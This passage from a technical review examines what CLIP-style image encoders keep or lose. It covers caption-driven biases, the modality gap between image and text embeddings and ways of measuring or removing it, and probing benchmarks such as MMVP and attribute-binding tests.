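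Wrong captions had a similar effect. When Cai and colleagues replaced a factor's value with a random one in 90 percent of captions, probes could no longer predict that factor well. These captions still match the image slightly more often than chance, but, as with camera tilt, learning the factor may reduce the loss too little for a real encoder to pick it up.

Cai and colleagues also counted how often captions in LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-2B, mention 146 visual concepts. On average, a given colour appears in 2.16 percent of captions and a given object in 1.63 percent, but a given type of photo editing appears in only about one caption in 8,500. CLIP models trained on this dataset were better at zero-shot classification of animals and objects than of emotions and personality traits, which captions mention less often. But emotions may also be harder to recognize. The researchers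 also note that their counts don't show how likely a caption is to mention a concept when the image contains it.

Incomplete captions may also explain why CLIP confuses "a yellow submarine and a blue bus" with "a blue submarine and a yellow bus". *CLIP Won’t Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why* (Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, 2025) attributes this failure to captions that leave things out, give few attributes and mainly describe whatever stands out most. The image embeddings do keep some information about which attribute belongs to which object, since linear probes in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) often recovered it.

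### Words printed in the image

Web captions often repeat text visible in the image, such as the title on a book cover or the slogan on a poster. The printed words may then predict the caption better than anything else in the image, even if they cover few pixels.

Lin, He and colleagues ran a text detector on LAION-2B for *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) and found text in 55 percent of the images. For a third of all images, the caption repeated at least one detected word exactly. About 15 percent of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30 percent if near matches are counted to allow for the detector's spelling errors.

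These figures may overstate how often web captions repeat text in their images. LAION-2B excludes pairs that OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity below 0.28, and CLIP scores pairs higher when the caption repeats text in the image. In CC12M, which was compiled without CLIP, 37 percent of the images contained text, but only 6 percent of caption words repeated it.

Lin and colleagues then painted over the text in LAION-2B images, and the average CLIP similarity between image and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas where other images had text lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the difference of 0.029 between the two results is enough to cut a caption's odds against a competing caption by a factor of about 17.

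To test whether the captions cause this, they trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 3 million pairs and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, mostly objects.

| Training pairs (3 million each) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| Images without text | 22.8% |
| Images with text | 7.1% |
| Images with text, captions repeat none of it | 19.3% |
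| Images with text, captions repeat only words from it | 1.2% |

In the fourth row, text in the images does little harm if the captions don't repeat it. When captions contain only the printed words, the model learns almost nothing about objects. Those captions tend to be shorter, which may explain part of the drop. Models trained on images with text were the best at matching a word to a picture of that word on a blank background.

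Removing images with text from the training data lowered the similarity between a picture of a word and the word itself. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 107 million LAION-2B pairs whose images had no text that the detector could find. The similarity averaged 0.163 for this model, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

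Printed words also affect individual neurons inside the encoder. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in the last convolutional layer of several CLIP image encoders. One neuron responds to photos of Spider-Man, drawings of him and images of the word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". They could interpret 76 percent of a random sample of 50 neurons.

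The encoder may still keep the difference between a spider and the word "spider" even though a neuron like this responds to both, because other neurons in the same layer respond to drawing styles or to particular letter patterns. Some information has no neuron of its own. For example, CLIP can often recognize that a photo comes from San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*.

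Goh and colleagues also measured how often a printed word could override the object in a photo. They placed the same word at eight positions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photos, changing only about 8 percent of the pixels, and classified the results with a linear probe on CLIP's features. With the word "trash" added, the probe classified 95.4 percent of the photos as "waste container". With "shark", it classified 62.2 percent as "great white shark". The probe doesn't use captions, so the effect isn't limited to comparisons between images and captions. But the test recorded only the probe's top prediction, so the features may still have contained information about the original object.

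### Longer and machine-written captions

If captions determine what an encoder keeps, more detailed captions should make it keep more. In their digit experiments, Schrodi and colleagues increased the number of attributes in each caption from one to five while keeping the images the same, and the object bias fell and accuracy rose. They also trained CLIP models on CC12M with full, half or quarter captions. The models trained on full captions had better retrieval (finding the right caption for an image) and a smaller modality gap than those trained on half captions, but Schrodi and colleagues don't report the object bias of these models.

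Training on longer captions may barely change what an encoder keeps if the first sentence is enough to match the image. People and language models both tend to start a long description with a summary. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) studied Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on 1.2 million images with captions of about 170 tokens. Removing the first sentence from test captions lowered Long-CLIP's accuracy at finding the right image by 17.1 percentage points. Its similarity scores for matching images and captions were slightly higher with the summary alone (0.320) than with the whole caption (0.308).

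Long-CLIP's training uses each caption twice, once in full and once with only its summary. When Lavoie and colleagues replaced the summary with the rest of the caption, retrieval accuracy on the same test rose from 75.2 to 80.9 percent. This gain doesn't show that the image encoder kept more detail, because retrieval depends on both encoders and part of the problem was in the text encoder. Adding "This is a photo." before a caption made retrieval worse for every model they tested, with especially large drops for SigLIP and SigLIP 2.

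Machine-written captions can also be too uniform. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) describes a finding that CLIP does worse at zero-shot classification when trained on full-length synthetic captions than on shortened ones. The suggested cause is that captioning models repeat the same sentence structures, which CLIP's text encoder then relies on. The text encoder may also be too small. It had 63 million parameters in these experiments, and it has to represent everything in a long caption before the image encoder can learn from it.

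The MMVP benchmark tests visual detail more directly, using pairs of images that CLIP encodes similarly despite clear visual differences. In *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), adding long captions to the training of a CLIP-type model raised its score from 20.7 to 26.1 percent. This suggests that long captions help with such details, but the model still failed on almost three quarters of the test.

In *FineViT*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced web captions on a much larger scale, training an encoder on 1.56 billion images with machine-written descriptions. It found the right caption for 80.7 percent of COCO images, compared with 72.8 percent for the largest SigLIP 2 model in their tests, but scored slightly lower on ImageNet, with 84.2 against 85.0 percent. The captions may not be the reason for either difference. The new encoder was first trained to reproduce features from DINOv3, an image-only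 encoder. It also used a different image resolution, and some of its training images came from COCO.

Machine-written captions have errors and omissions. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), which also relies on such captions, warns that they may include details that aren't in the image. Three VLMs wrote the captions for FineViT, and if all three tend to leave out the same visual detail, such as which way an object faces, it will be missing from most of the captions, however long they are.

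## The modality gap between image and text embeddings

Training pulls each image's pooled embedding towards its caption's embedding, yet in CLIP and SigLIP, images and captions still occupy separate regions of the shared space. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, a modality being a type of input such as images or text. Schrodi and colleagues attribute both the gap and object bias to information imbalance, so a wide gap might seem to mean that an encoder has lost visual detail.

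### Measuring the gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the gap as the distance between two averages, one over the image embeddings uᵢ and one over the caption vectors vᵢ:

centre distance = ‖ mean(uᵢ) − mean(vᵢ) ‖

For CLIP and 5,000 captioned photos from COCO, this distance is 0.82. All the vectors have length 1, so the largest possible distance is 2.

Yi and colleagues found the gap so wide that two unrelated photos usually have more similar embeddings than a photo and its own caption. Zero-shot classification still works because it compares a photo only with texts, which are all on the other side of the gap.

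The centre distance does not account for how widely a model spreads its embeddings. The same distance matters more when the embeddings occupy a small part of the space than when they spread over all of it. The centres can also coincide while every image is far from its own caption. Schrodi and colleagues therefore propose a relative modality gap, m / (m + w), where m is the average distance between an image and its caption, and w is the average distance between two images or two captions.

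Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, also train a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50 percent means the two are mixed together, and 100 percent means they are completely separate. This measure can give a very different result from the centre distance. In one experiment the classifier reached 100 percent accuracy although the centres were only 0.06 apart, because even a small offset separates two groups of points if it is consistent.

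### Networks start out with a gap

The modality gap exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, gives any two images nearly the same embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. The embeddings occupy a narrow cone, even when the input is random noise. Training widens the cone, but the average similarity was still 0.47 for CLIP's trained image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder.

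The cone comes from the nonlinear steps between layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0, so its output vectors have no negative coordinates and all point in broadly similar directions. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, passing them through a wide layer with random weights and ReLU raises it to about 0.32. A second such layer raises it to 0.49, and a third to 0.60.

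The direction of the cone depends on the random starting weights. Liang and colleagues initialized one network 25 times, and each version placed the same data in a different cone. CLIP's two encoders therefore produce embeddings in different cones before training, and would do so even if both received images.

To see how much of this initial gap survives, Liang and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on COCO at a fixed temperature of 0.01. With the usual random initialization, the distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In other runs, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which cut the initial distance to 0.04, and training then widened it to 0.75. Removing most of the initial gap therefore made the final gap much smaller, but it was still more than half as large as with the usual initialization.

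### Why the loss allows a gap

Liang and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's loss would be lower without the gap. They moved the group of image embeddings and the group of caption embeddings towards each other, rescaled every vector to length 1, and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the groups came closer together. This increase gradually disappeared at higher temperatures.

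The test moves each group almost as a block, so it can't rule out a different arrangement that has no gap and an equally low loss. Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, use a simplified model in which such an arrangement is easy to find. Start with image embeddings x and caption vectors y that have the same average. Then add one coordinate to each:

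image: (√(1 − γ²) x, γ)  caption: (√(1 − γ²) y, −γ)

The vectors still have length 1, but the centres are now 2γ apart. The cosine similarity of an image and a caption changes from x·y to

(1 − γ²) x·y − γ².

The last term is the same for every pair, so it cancels in CLIP's loss, which depends only on differences between scores. In SigLIP, the learned offset b can cancel it. The factor 1 − γ² shrinks all differences between scores, exactly as a higher temperature would. At a gap of 0.82, γ is 0.41 and the factor is 0.83. In this simplified model, an encoder pair with that gap and a temperature of 0.01 has the same loss as one with no gap and a temperature of 0.012.

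The gap therefore acts like a second temperature, so if the actual temperature can adjust, the loss hardly constrains the gap's width.

Schrodi and colleagues' example of a gap at the lowest possible loss fits this reading. They searched for the best positions of two images and two captions on a circle, with a third of the pairs mismatched, and the best arrangement they found had a gap. But their search moved in steps of 6 degrees. If the temperature is 1, the loss is lowest when the cosine similarity of a matched pair exceeds that of a mismatched pair by ln 2 = 0.69. Their arrangement achieves this with similarities of 0.10 and −0.59. Placing each image exactly on its matching caption, with the two pairs 72 degrees apart, achieves it with 1 and 0.31, so the lowest loss doesn't require a gap here.

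### Uncertain pairs and low temperatures

Widening the gap can lower the training loss when the scores are too confident, because it shrinks the differences between similarities. Suppose an image's own caption has a cosine similarity 0.05 lower than a competing caption. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is 5.0, and halving the difference would reduce it to 2.6. If the right caption is 0.05 ahead instead, halving its lead adds only 0.07 to the loss. Halving all differences therefore lowers the average loss if more than about 3 percent of the matches are wrong. At a temperature of 0.1, it would help only if more than 41 percent were wrong.

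Mager and colleagues make a general version of this argument. When some errors are unavoidable and the temperature is low, the loss falls if all similarities move closer to their average. The captions then form a tight cluster some distance from the images, and this separation is the modality gap.

In one experiment, researchers trained two image encoders together with CLIP's loss. The encoders had the same architecture and started with the same weights, but didn't share them during training. Each received its own randomly rotated, cropped and noisy version of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the encoders' outputs moved 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier could always identify which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09 the distance was 0.07, and at high temperatures the classifier did no better than chance.

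Fahim and colleagues had run a similar experiment with pairs of identical photos. They used two image encoders, moved the second encoder's embeddings onto the first's before training, and trained on 2,048 COCO images until the loss reached zero. The centres of the two sets of embeddings ended up only 0.06 apart. Schrodi and colleagues repeated this and got the same distance. When they randomly cropped the second image of each pair half of the time, the distance rose to 0.27.

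| Experiment | Paired inputs | Centre distance before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Photo and caption | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Liang and colleagues, encoders aligned first | Photo and caption | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Fahim and colleagues | Two identical photos | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | Photo and copy, cropped half of the time | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | Two distorted versions of a digit | About 0 | 0.75 |
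| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.09 | Two distorted versions of a digit | About 0 | 0.07 |

The networks and datasets differ, so the distances aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that a large gap requires both a low temperature and pairs whose members differ. Mager and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss and the separate encoders rather than to peculiarities of the data. However, their digit pairs differed in ways that neither encoder could predict from its input.

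A caption differs from its image far more than a cropped photo differs from the original. In the digit dataset that Schrodi and colleagues built, the modality gap shrank as captions included more of the image's attributes. When captions included all of them, training closed even a large initial gap.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that the gap acts as a second temperature setting. They trained a CLIP model on full web captions, then continued training it on only a quarter of each caption, which makes the right match less certain. The gap widened much more when they froze the temperature than when they let it adjust. The model's predictions became about equally uncertain in both cases.

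Yaras and colleagues explain why a gap that opens early can persist after most pairs match. At the start of training, nearly every image or text embedding is closer to a wrong match than to its correct one, which pushes the image and text embeddings apart. In all 100 random initializations of CLIP, the distance between the centres of the two groups increased during the first ten steps, by about 0.15 on average. Once the pairs match, making the scores more confident lowers the loss. Training can do this by closing the gap or by lowering the temperature, and the temperature falls faster than the gap closes.

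In a simplified model of training, the gap after t steps is at least proportional to 1/(log t)². If it shrank at exactly that rate, halving the gap that remained after 10,000 steps would take until about step 450,000. The gap followed this curve in a standard CLIP model trained on 2,048 COCO pairs. Keeping the temperature high or swapping some image and text features during training shrank it further.

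### Collapse into different subspaces

Yi and colleagues ask where the embeddings would be if training reached the lowest possible loss. They prove that if the encoders can place every image and caption freely, each image coincides with its caption and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere, so there is no gap. Keeping each modality in a cone doesn't change this result, because the centres of the two cones still converge.

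The result changes if each modality occupies its own hyperplane, a flat slice of the space with one dimension fewer. At the lowest possible loss, the angle between the two centres is then the smallest angle the hyperplanes can form with each other, instead of zero. CLIP's embeddings of COCO partially collapse in this way. On three image classification datasets, the angle between the centres was 71 to 75 degrees.

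However, the proof assumes that the hyperplanes are tilted relative to each other and doesn't explain how they arise. It also assumes that an encoder can always give an image exactly the same embedding as its caption, which an image encoder can't do without information about which details the caption includes. Information imbalance might therefore be one reason for the collapse, although Yi and colleagues don't test this.

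### Which explanations conflict

The clearest conflict is between Fahim and colleagues, who consider the gap inherent to a contrastive loss with two encoders, and Yi and colleagues, who prove that this loss tends to close it. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the gap. Fahim and colleagues rely on the linear classifier, even though the distance between their image and text centres is only 0.06, less than a tenth of CLIP's. Schrodi and colleagues removed the encoders and optimized 1,000 random pairs of eight-dimensional vectors directly. The relative gap fell from 0.50 to 0.006, so the loss alone can nearly close a gap.

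Eight dimensions may be too few for a fair test, though. Fahim and colleagues found that the loss closed the gap completely in three dimensions. When they fine-tuned CLIP with smaller embeddings, the centre distance was 0.10 with 32 dimensions, 0.31 with 64 and 0.66 with 128. They attribute the gap to embeddings using only a small part of a large space, much like the collapse Yi and colleagues describe.

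Initialization can't be the whole cause, because gaps appeared between encoders with identical starting weights and closed in digit models whose embeddings started far apart. It can still affect how much of a gap remains when training ends. Mismatched pairs, information imbalance and low temperature are compatible explanations. Incomplete captions make matches uncertain, so extreme scores risk a high loss, which a low temperature multiplies. With a learned temperature, later training then does little to close the gap.

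Most of this evidence comes from handwritten digits or a few thousand COCO images. No experiment here separates these causes at the scale of CLIP's 400 million training pairs.

### One direction accounts for most of the separation

Schrodi and colleagues found that most coordinates of CLIP's embeddings have similar averages for images and captions, but a few have very different averages. Two coordinates are enough to separate image embeddings from caption embeddings perfectly.

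Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, looked for the gap in any direction, not just along single coordinates. They pooled the image and text embeddings and found the direction in which the pooled set varies most. Across 23 combinations of a CLIP or SigLIP encoder with a dataset, this direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 percent of the squared distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings.

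The difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding is a single vector, so one direction always contains all of it. This vector nearly coincides with the direction of greatest variation, which makes the difference between images and texts the largest in the space. The direction also stayed almost the same across datasets. Position along it separated images from texts perfectly, while position along random directions did no better than chance on average.

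### Four ways to remove the gap

Earlier attempts to remove the gap after training produced contradictory results. Sharma and Saxena show that this is partly because researchers used different operations and tested them on different tasks. They compared four operations. Here v is the direction of greatest variation, and an embedding's coordinate along v is its dot product with v.

| Operation | Classification accuracy | Image-text retrieval | Mixed search |
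|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average coordinate along v | −2.1 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the coordinate along v | −2.1 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.1 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full average and rescale | +2.5 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The retrieval score is the share of searches with the right match in the first one, five or ten results, averaged over the three cut-offs. Mixed search ranks images and texts together in one list. Its score also runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear near the top.

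In classification, Sharma and Saxena subtract a, the average image coordinate along v, from the image only. This changes the score for a class with text vector t by −a(v·t). Because v·t differs between classes, their scores change by different amounts, which favours some classes over others. If a is 0.4 and two class texts differ by 0.03 along v, their scores shift by 0.012 relative to each other, which at CLIP's temperature changes the odds between them by a factor of 3.3.

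In the experiment, 27 percent of predictions changed. Of all images, 7.8 percent went from right to wrong and 5.8 percent from wrong to right, which accounts for the net loss of about 2 points. The same mechanism may explain why Liang and colleagues got small gains on some datasets by widening the gap and on others by narrowing it. For example, widening it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, from 90.1 to 90.8 percent, while narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1 to 56.5 percent.

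Rescaling after deletion does more damage because it stretches some embeddings more than others. A candidate whose embedding has a coordinate of 0.4 along v has a length of 0.92 after deletion, so rescaling raises its scores by 9 percent. For a candidate with a coordinate of 0.5, the length is 0.87 and the increase is 15 percent. The second candidate therefore gains on the first regardless of how well either matches the query. Rescaling lowered the average retrieval score from 0.851 to 0.707. When Sharma and Saxena corrected the scores using each candidate's length before rescaling, the average recovered to 0.844, so most of the drop came from distorted scores rather than lost information.

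Removing the gap improves mixed search because the gap otherwise places unrelated photos above a query photo's own caption. In a larger set of mixed-search tests, deleting the coordinate along v raised the average score from 0.0002 to 0.216, and subtracting the full average embeddings raised it to 0.242. Deleting random directions made no difference.

Subtracting the full averages worked best on all three tasks, probably because it corrects every coordinate and keeps the variation along v. Image and text embeddings were still distinguishable in 21 of the 23 combinations, so the gap also includes differences in how they spread around their centres.

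Removing coordinates without regard to what they contain can reduce accuracy much more than shifting the embeddings. Yi and colleagues compared three methods of narrowing the gap on CIFAR-10, where CLIP's accuracy was 89.0 percent. Shifting the image embeddings towards the text embeddings lowered it to 81.0 percent, and removing the coordinates that differ most between the two lowered it to 14.9 percent. Their own method, which keeps only the directions that images and captions share, lowered it to 86.4 percent while reducing the angle between the centres of the image and text embeddings from 75 to 5 degrees.

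### Do models with a smaller gap perform better?

Schrodi and colleagues compared the size of the modality gap with performance in 98 contrastive encoders. Models with a larger gap did slightly better, if there was any relationship. But model size, embedding size and the amount of training data were more strongly related to performance, and larger models may simply have larger gaps.

To reduce this problem, Schrodi and colleagues compared only models trained on the same dataset. Across five datasets and two tasks, a smaller relative gap was associated with better performance in seven of ten comparisons. Only three of the ten results were statistically significant, and in one of those three a larger gap was associated with better performance. They conclude that the gap is worth reducing, but these results are weak evidence for that conclusion.

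Training can change the gap more directly, although it usually changes other things too. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with the ordinary loss and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. They then tried a much higher temperature and a modified loss. The modified loss sometimes swaps images and captions, so an image must also differ from other images and a caption from other captions.

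| Fine-tuning method | Centre distance | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Modified loss, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| Modified loss, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Methods that close most of the gap can thus give slightly better or much worse results. A linear probe identified the objects in an image better from the high-temperature model's embeddings than from the first model's, with an average precision of 70 percent compared with 18 percent. The drop in zero-shot accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the high-temperature model's embeddings had lost information about the objects. Low temperatures crowd the embeddings into a small region, which may have made the first model's embeddings hard for this probe to learn from.

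Fahim and colleagues instead added terms to the loss that spread the embeddings out and pull matching pairs together. In a 128-dimensional version of CLIP, this cut the centre distance from 0.66 to 0.08 or 0.14, depending on which terms they used. Retrieval stayed about the same and average zero-shot accuracy rose slightly. Yaras and colleagues found, by contrast, that models trained from scratch on COCO had better retrieval when the gap was smaller, but the gap had no clear effect on zero-shot classification or linear probes.

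### An offset is not a loss of information

If an encoder adds the same vector g to every image embedding, the difference between any two embeddings stays the same, because (x₁ + g) − (x₂ + g) = x₁ − x₂. The offset indicates that the input was an image but contains no information about which image, and subtracting g restores the original embedding exactly.

A connector can do this subtraction without any special design. If its first layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix W and adds a bias b, then

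W(x + g) + b = Wx + (Wg + b).

The bracketed term is constant, so a different bias in the layer can cancel the offset. The same is true of a linear probe. Because pooled embeddings have length 1, a gap also shrinks the other coordinates, but only slightly. In the simplified model of Yaras and colleagues, a gap of 0.82 shrinks them by 9 percent, which larger weights in W can undo.

This argument applies only to the constant part of the gap. Embeddings of the same modality also differ in their position along the gap direction, and the losses from deleting that direction suggest that these differences are useful. Removing the direction entirely can therefore discard information that the gap did not affect.

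A gap can also exist without any loss that matters for the task. In the experiment with cropped photos, the centres were 0.27 apart, but the model still matched every test image to its copy. Conversely, an encoder could have zero gap and still discard everything that captions leave out, such as camera tilt, if it placed each image embedding exactly on its caption's embedding.

Yaras and colleagues tested their COCO models on a version of the MMVP benchmark for contrastive encoders. The model trained with the ordinary loss had a gap of 0.294 and scored 14.3 percent. A model trained at a fixed high temperature had a gap of 0.019 and scored 14.8 percent, while another model with a gap of 0.122 scored 11.9 percent. Narrowing the gap by a factor of 15 barely changed the models' performance on visual detail, though these were weak models trained on little data.

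Information imbalance may still cause both a gap and a loss of detail. In the digit experiments, more complete captions reduced both the gap and the object bias. But the width of the gap doesn't show how much detail is missing, because temperature and initialization also affect the width.

All of these studies also measure the gap on pooled embeddings, whereas most VLMs, such as LLaVA, use patch tokens. A patch token in CLIP ViT-L/14 has more dimensions than a caption vector, so the two don't share a space in which to measure a distance.

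## What can still be read out of the encoder's features

Researchers test whether a visual detail survives encoding by trying to read it out of the features. Readouts range in complexity from comparing two vectors to training a language model or an image decoder on the encoder's output. If any readout recovers the detail and guessing can't explain the success, the features contain it. A failure is harder to interpret, because a stronger readout might have succeeded.

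### CLIP-blind pairs

Cosine similarity needs no training, so it is a practical way to search large collections for images that an encoder confuses. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web images, for pairs that CLIP encodes alike and DINOv2 does not. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings and below 0.6 between DINOv2 embeddings, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

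Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.95 can still be detectably different. When scaled to length 1, they are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) = 0.32 apart. Liang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.47 between photos in CLIP's space, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.03, so 0.32 is almost a third of the typical distance. The search also can't find pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates.

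Tong and colleagues picked 150 pairs of images and wrote a question about the visible difference in each pair, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" They asked VLMs the question separately for each image. In this benchmark, MMVP, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing scores 25 percent. People answered 95.7 percent of the 300 questions correctly. Of the VLMs tested around the end of 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25 percent, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

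A model can score below chance on pairs because the correct answers for the two images differ. If it gives the same answer for both, it gets exactly one right and no credit for the pair. *ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 answered 54.7 percent of questions correctly but got both answers right in only 18.7 percent of pairs. These figures imply that it got exactly one answer right in 72 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so in most pairs it gave the same answer for both images despite the visible difference.

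Newer models do much better, but some published scores count questions instead of pairs. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) report 71.67 percent for the smallest model they tested in *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*. This must be a share of questions, because 71.67 percent of 150 pairs is not a whole number. If a model answers a share q of the questions correctly, its share of correct pairs is at least 2q − 1, with the minimum reached when every error is in a different pair.

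| Model | Questions correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.7% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 71.7% | at least 43.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79.0% | at least 58.0% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 80.7% | at least 61.3% |
| People | 95.7% | at least 91.4% |

The first two rows come from Nguyen and colleagues and the next three from Yang and colleagues. For commercial models, the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives 70.7 percent for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the scores it lists correspond to whole numbers of pairs, which suggests that they were calculated by pair. Newer VLMs such as Qwen3-VL also have newer encoders, so this progress doesn't show that the original CLIP encoder kept more than its 2024 scores implied.

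Tong and colleagues also built a version for contrastive encoders, MMVP-VLM, in which the encoder must match two images to two short descriptions. CLIP ViT-L/14 matched about 20 percent of the pairs correctly and SigLIP about 37 percent. A CLIP-type model with 5 billion parameters reached 33 percent, so size alone didn't solve the problem.

The benchmark sorts its pairs into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint. According to Tong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 tends to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7, and they conclude that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to VLMs. But the correlation may arise because some patterns are harder for any model. The scores for single patterns are also noisy. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair moves a score by 6.7 points. On colour,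 the two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 53 and 20 percent, a difference of five pairs.

### Which colour belongs to which object

A linear probe can pick out one direction in the embedding and ignore the rest, which cosine similarity can't do. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, by Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, uses probes to examine attribute binding, the link between an attribute and its object. An encoder without binding would represent "an orange square and a blue triangle" as two colours and two shapes, with no record of which colour belongs to which shape.

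CLIP does little better than chance at telling the right caption from one with the colours swapped. To test the image and caption embeddings separately, Koishigarina and colleagues trained one linear probe per object on the image embeddings of computer-generated scenes with two objects. The probe for cubes, for example, predicts the cube's colour. They trained similar probes on the caption embeddings.

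| Dataset | Choosing the right caption | Probe on images | Probe on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 58% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 53% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, positions randomized) | 50% | 95% | 100% |

In PUG:SPAR, the animal on the left was always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right red or stone-textured. A probe could therefore do well by learning positions instead of binding, meaning which attribute belongs to which animal. The third dataset removes this shortcut, and probe accuracy on it fell only to 95 percent.

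If an embedding encoded both colours in a scene but not which one belonged to the cube, a probe could still predict the cube's colour correctly about half the time. The 12 percent expected from guessing among eight colours is therefore too low a baseline. To measure a better one, Koishigarina and colleagues trained image encoders to recognize every attribute without linking it to an object. Probes on these encoders reached 66 percent. CLIP's 96 percent is well above that, so its pooled embedding does contain information about which colour belongs to which object.

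Accuracy fell from about 90 percent with two objects to about 60 percent in crowded scenes. In a different test, the probe had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so neither colour nor shape alone set it apart. Accuracy stayed above 80 percent with up to 35 objects, while a comparison with captions remained at chance.

How can both embeddings contain the binding while their dot product misses it? Suppose that b is 1 for an orange square with a blue triangle and −1 for the reverse. The image encoder puts b in the second coordinate and the text encoder puts it in the third:

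image: (c, b, 0)  caption: (c, 0, b)

The dot product is c² whether or not the bindings match, because each b is multiplied by 0. A matrix that moves the caption's third coordinate to the second adds no information to either embedding, but it changes the score to c² + 1 for a match and c² − 1 for a mismatch.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix A on CLIP's caption vectors, replacing the score u·v with u·(Av) and leaving both encoders frozen. They included captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers during training. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose to between 94 and 97 percent on the three datasets. The probes' weights support the explanation, since the cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and the text probes rose from 0.09–0.20 to 0.65–0.78.

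The gains on real photographs were smaller. On one standard test of attributes, accuracy rose from 63 to 69 percent, compared with 71 percent after retraining all of CLIP on similar captions. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at ordinary classification. Real scenes are more varied than the generated ones, so the probes may not get near-perfect scores on them.

### The same encoder with a language model attached

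A language model can extract much more from the encoder's features than a linear probe can, because it can combine hundreds of patch tokens in nonlinear ways and receives the question along with the image. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares CLIP ViT-L/14 with VLMs that use the same encoder with its weights frozen. If such a VLM succeeds where CLIP fails, the encoder can't be the reason for CLIP's failure.

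Their main test, What'sUp, uses pairs of photos that differ only in how two objects are arranged, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. CLIP's choice is the caption with the higher cosine similarity to the photo. Li and colleagues ask each VLM whether the image shows what the caption describes, and score the caption by the probability of "Yes". A pair counts as correct only if both photos get the right caption, so chance is again 25 percent.

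In one set of left-right pairs, CLIP got 1.9 percent right and LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2 percent. CLIP chose the right caption for 49 percent of single photos, so it must have given both photos the same caption in 94 percent of pairs. Its choice depends only on the sign of

u · (v_left − v_right),

where u is the photo's embedding and the v's are the caption vectors. Moving the mug rarely changed that sign. But this measures u along one direction out of 768, and the two embeddings could differ clearly along the others.

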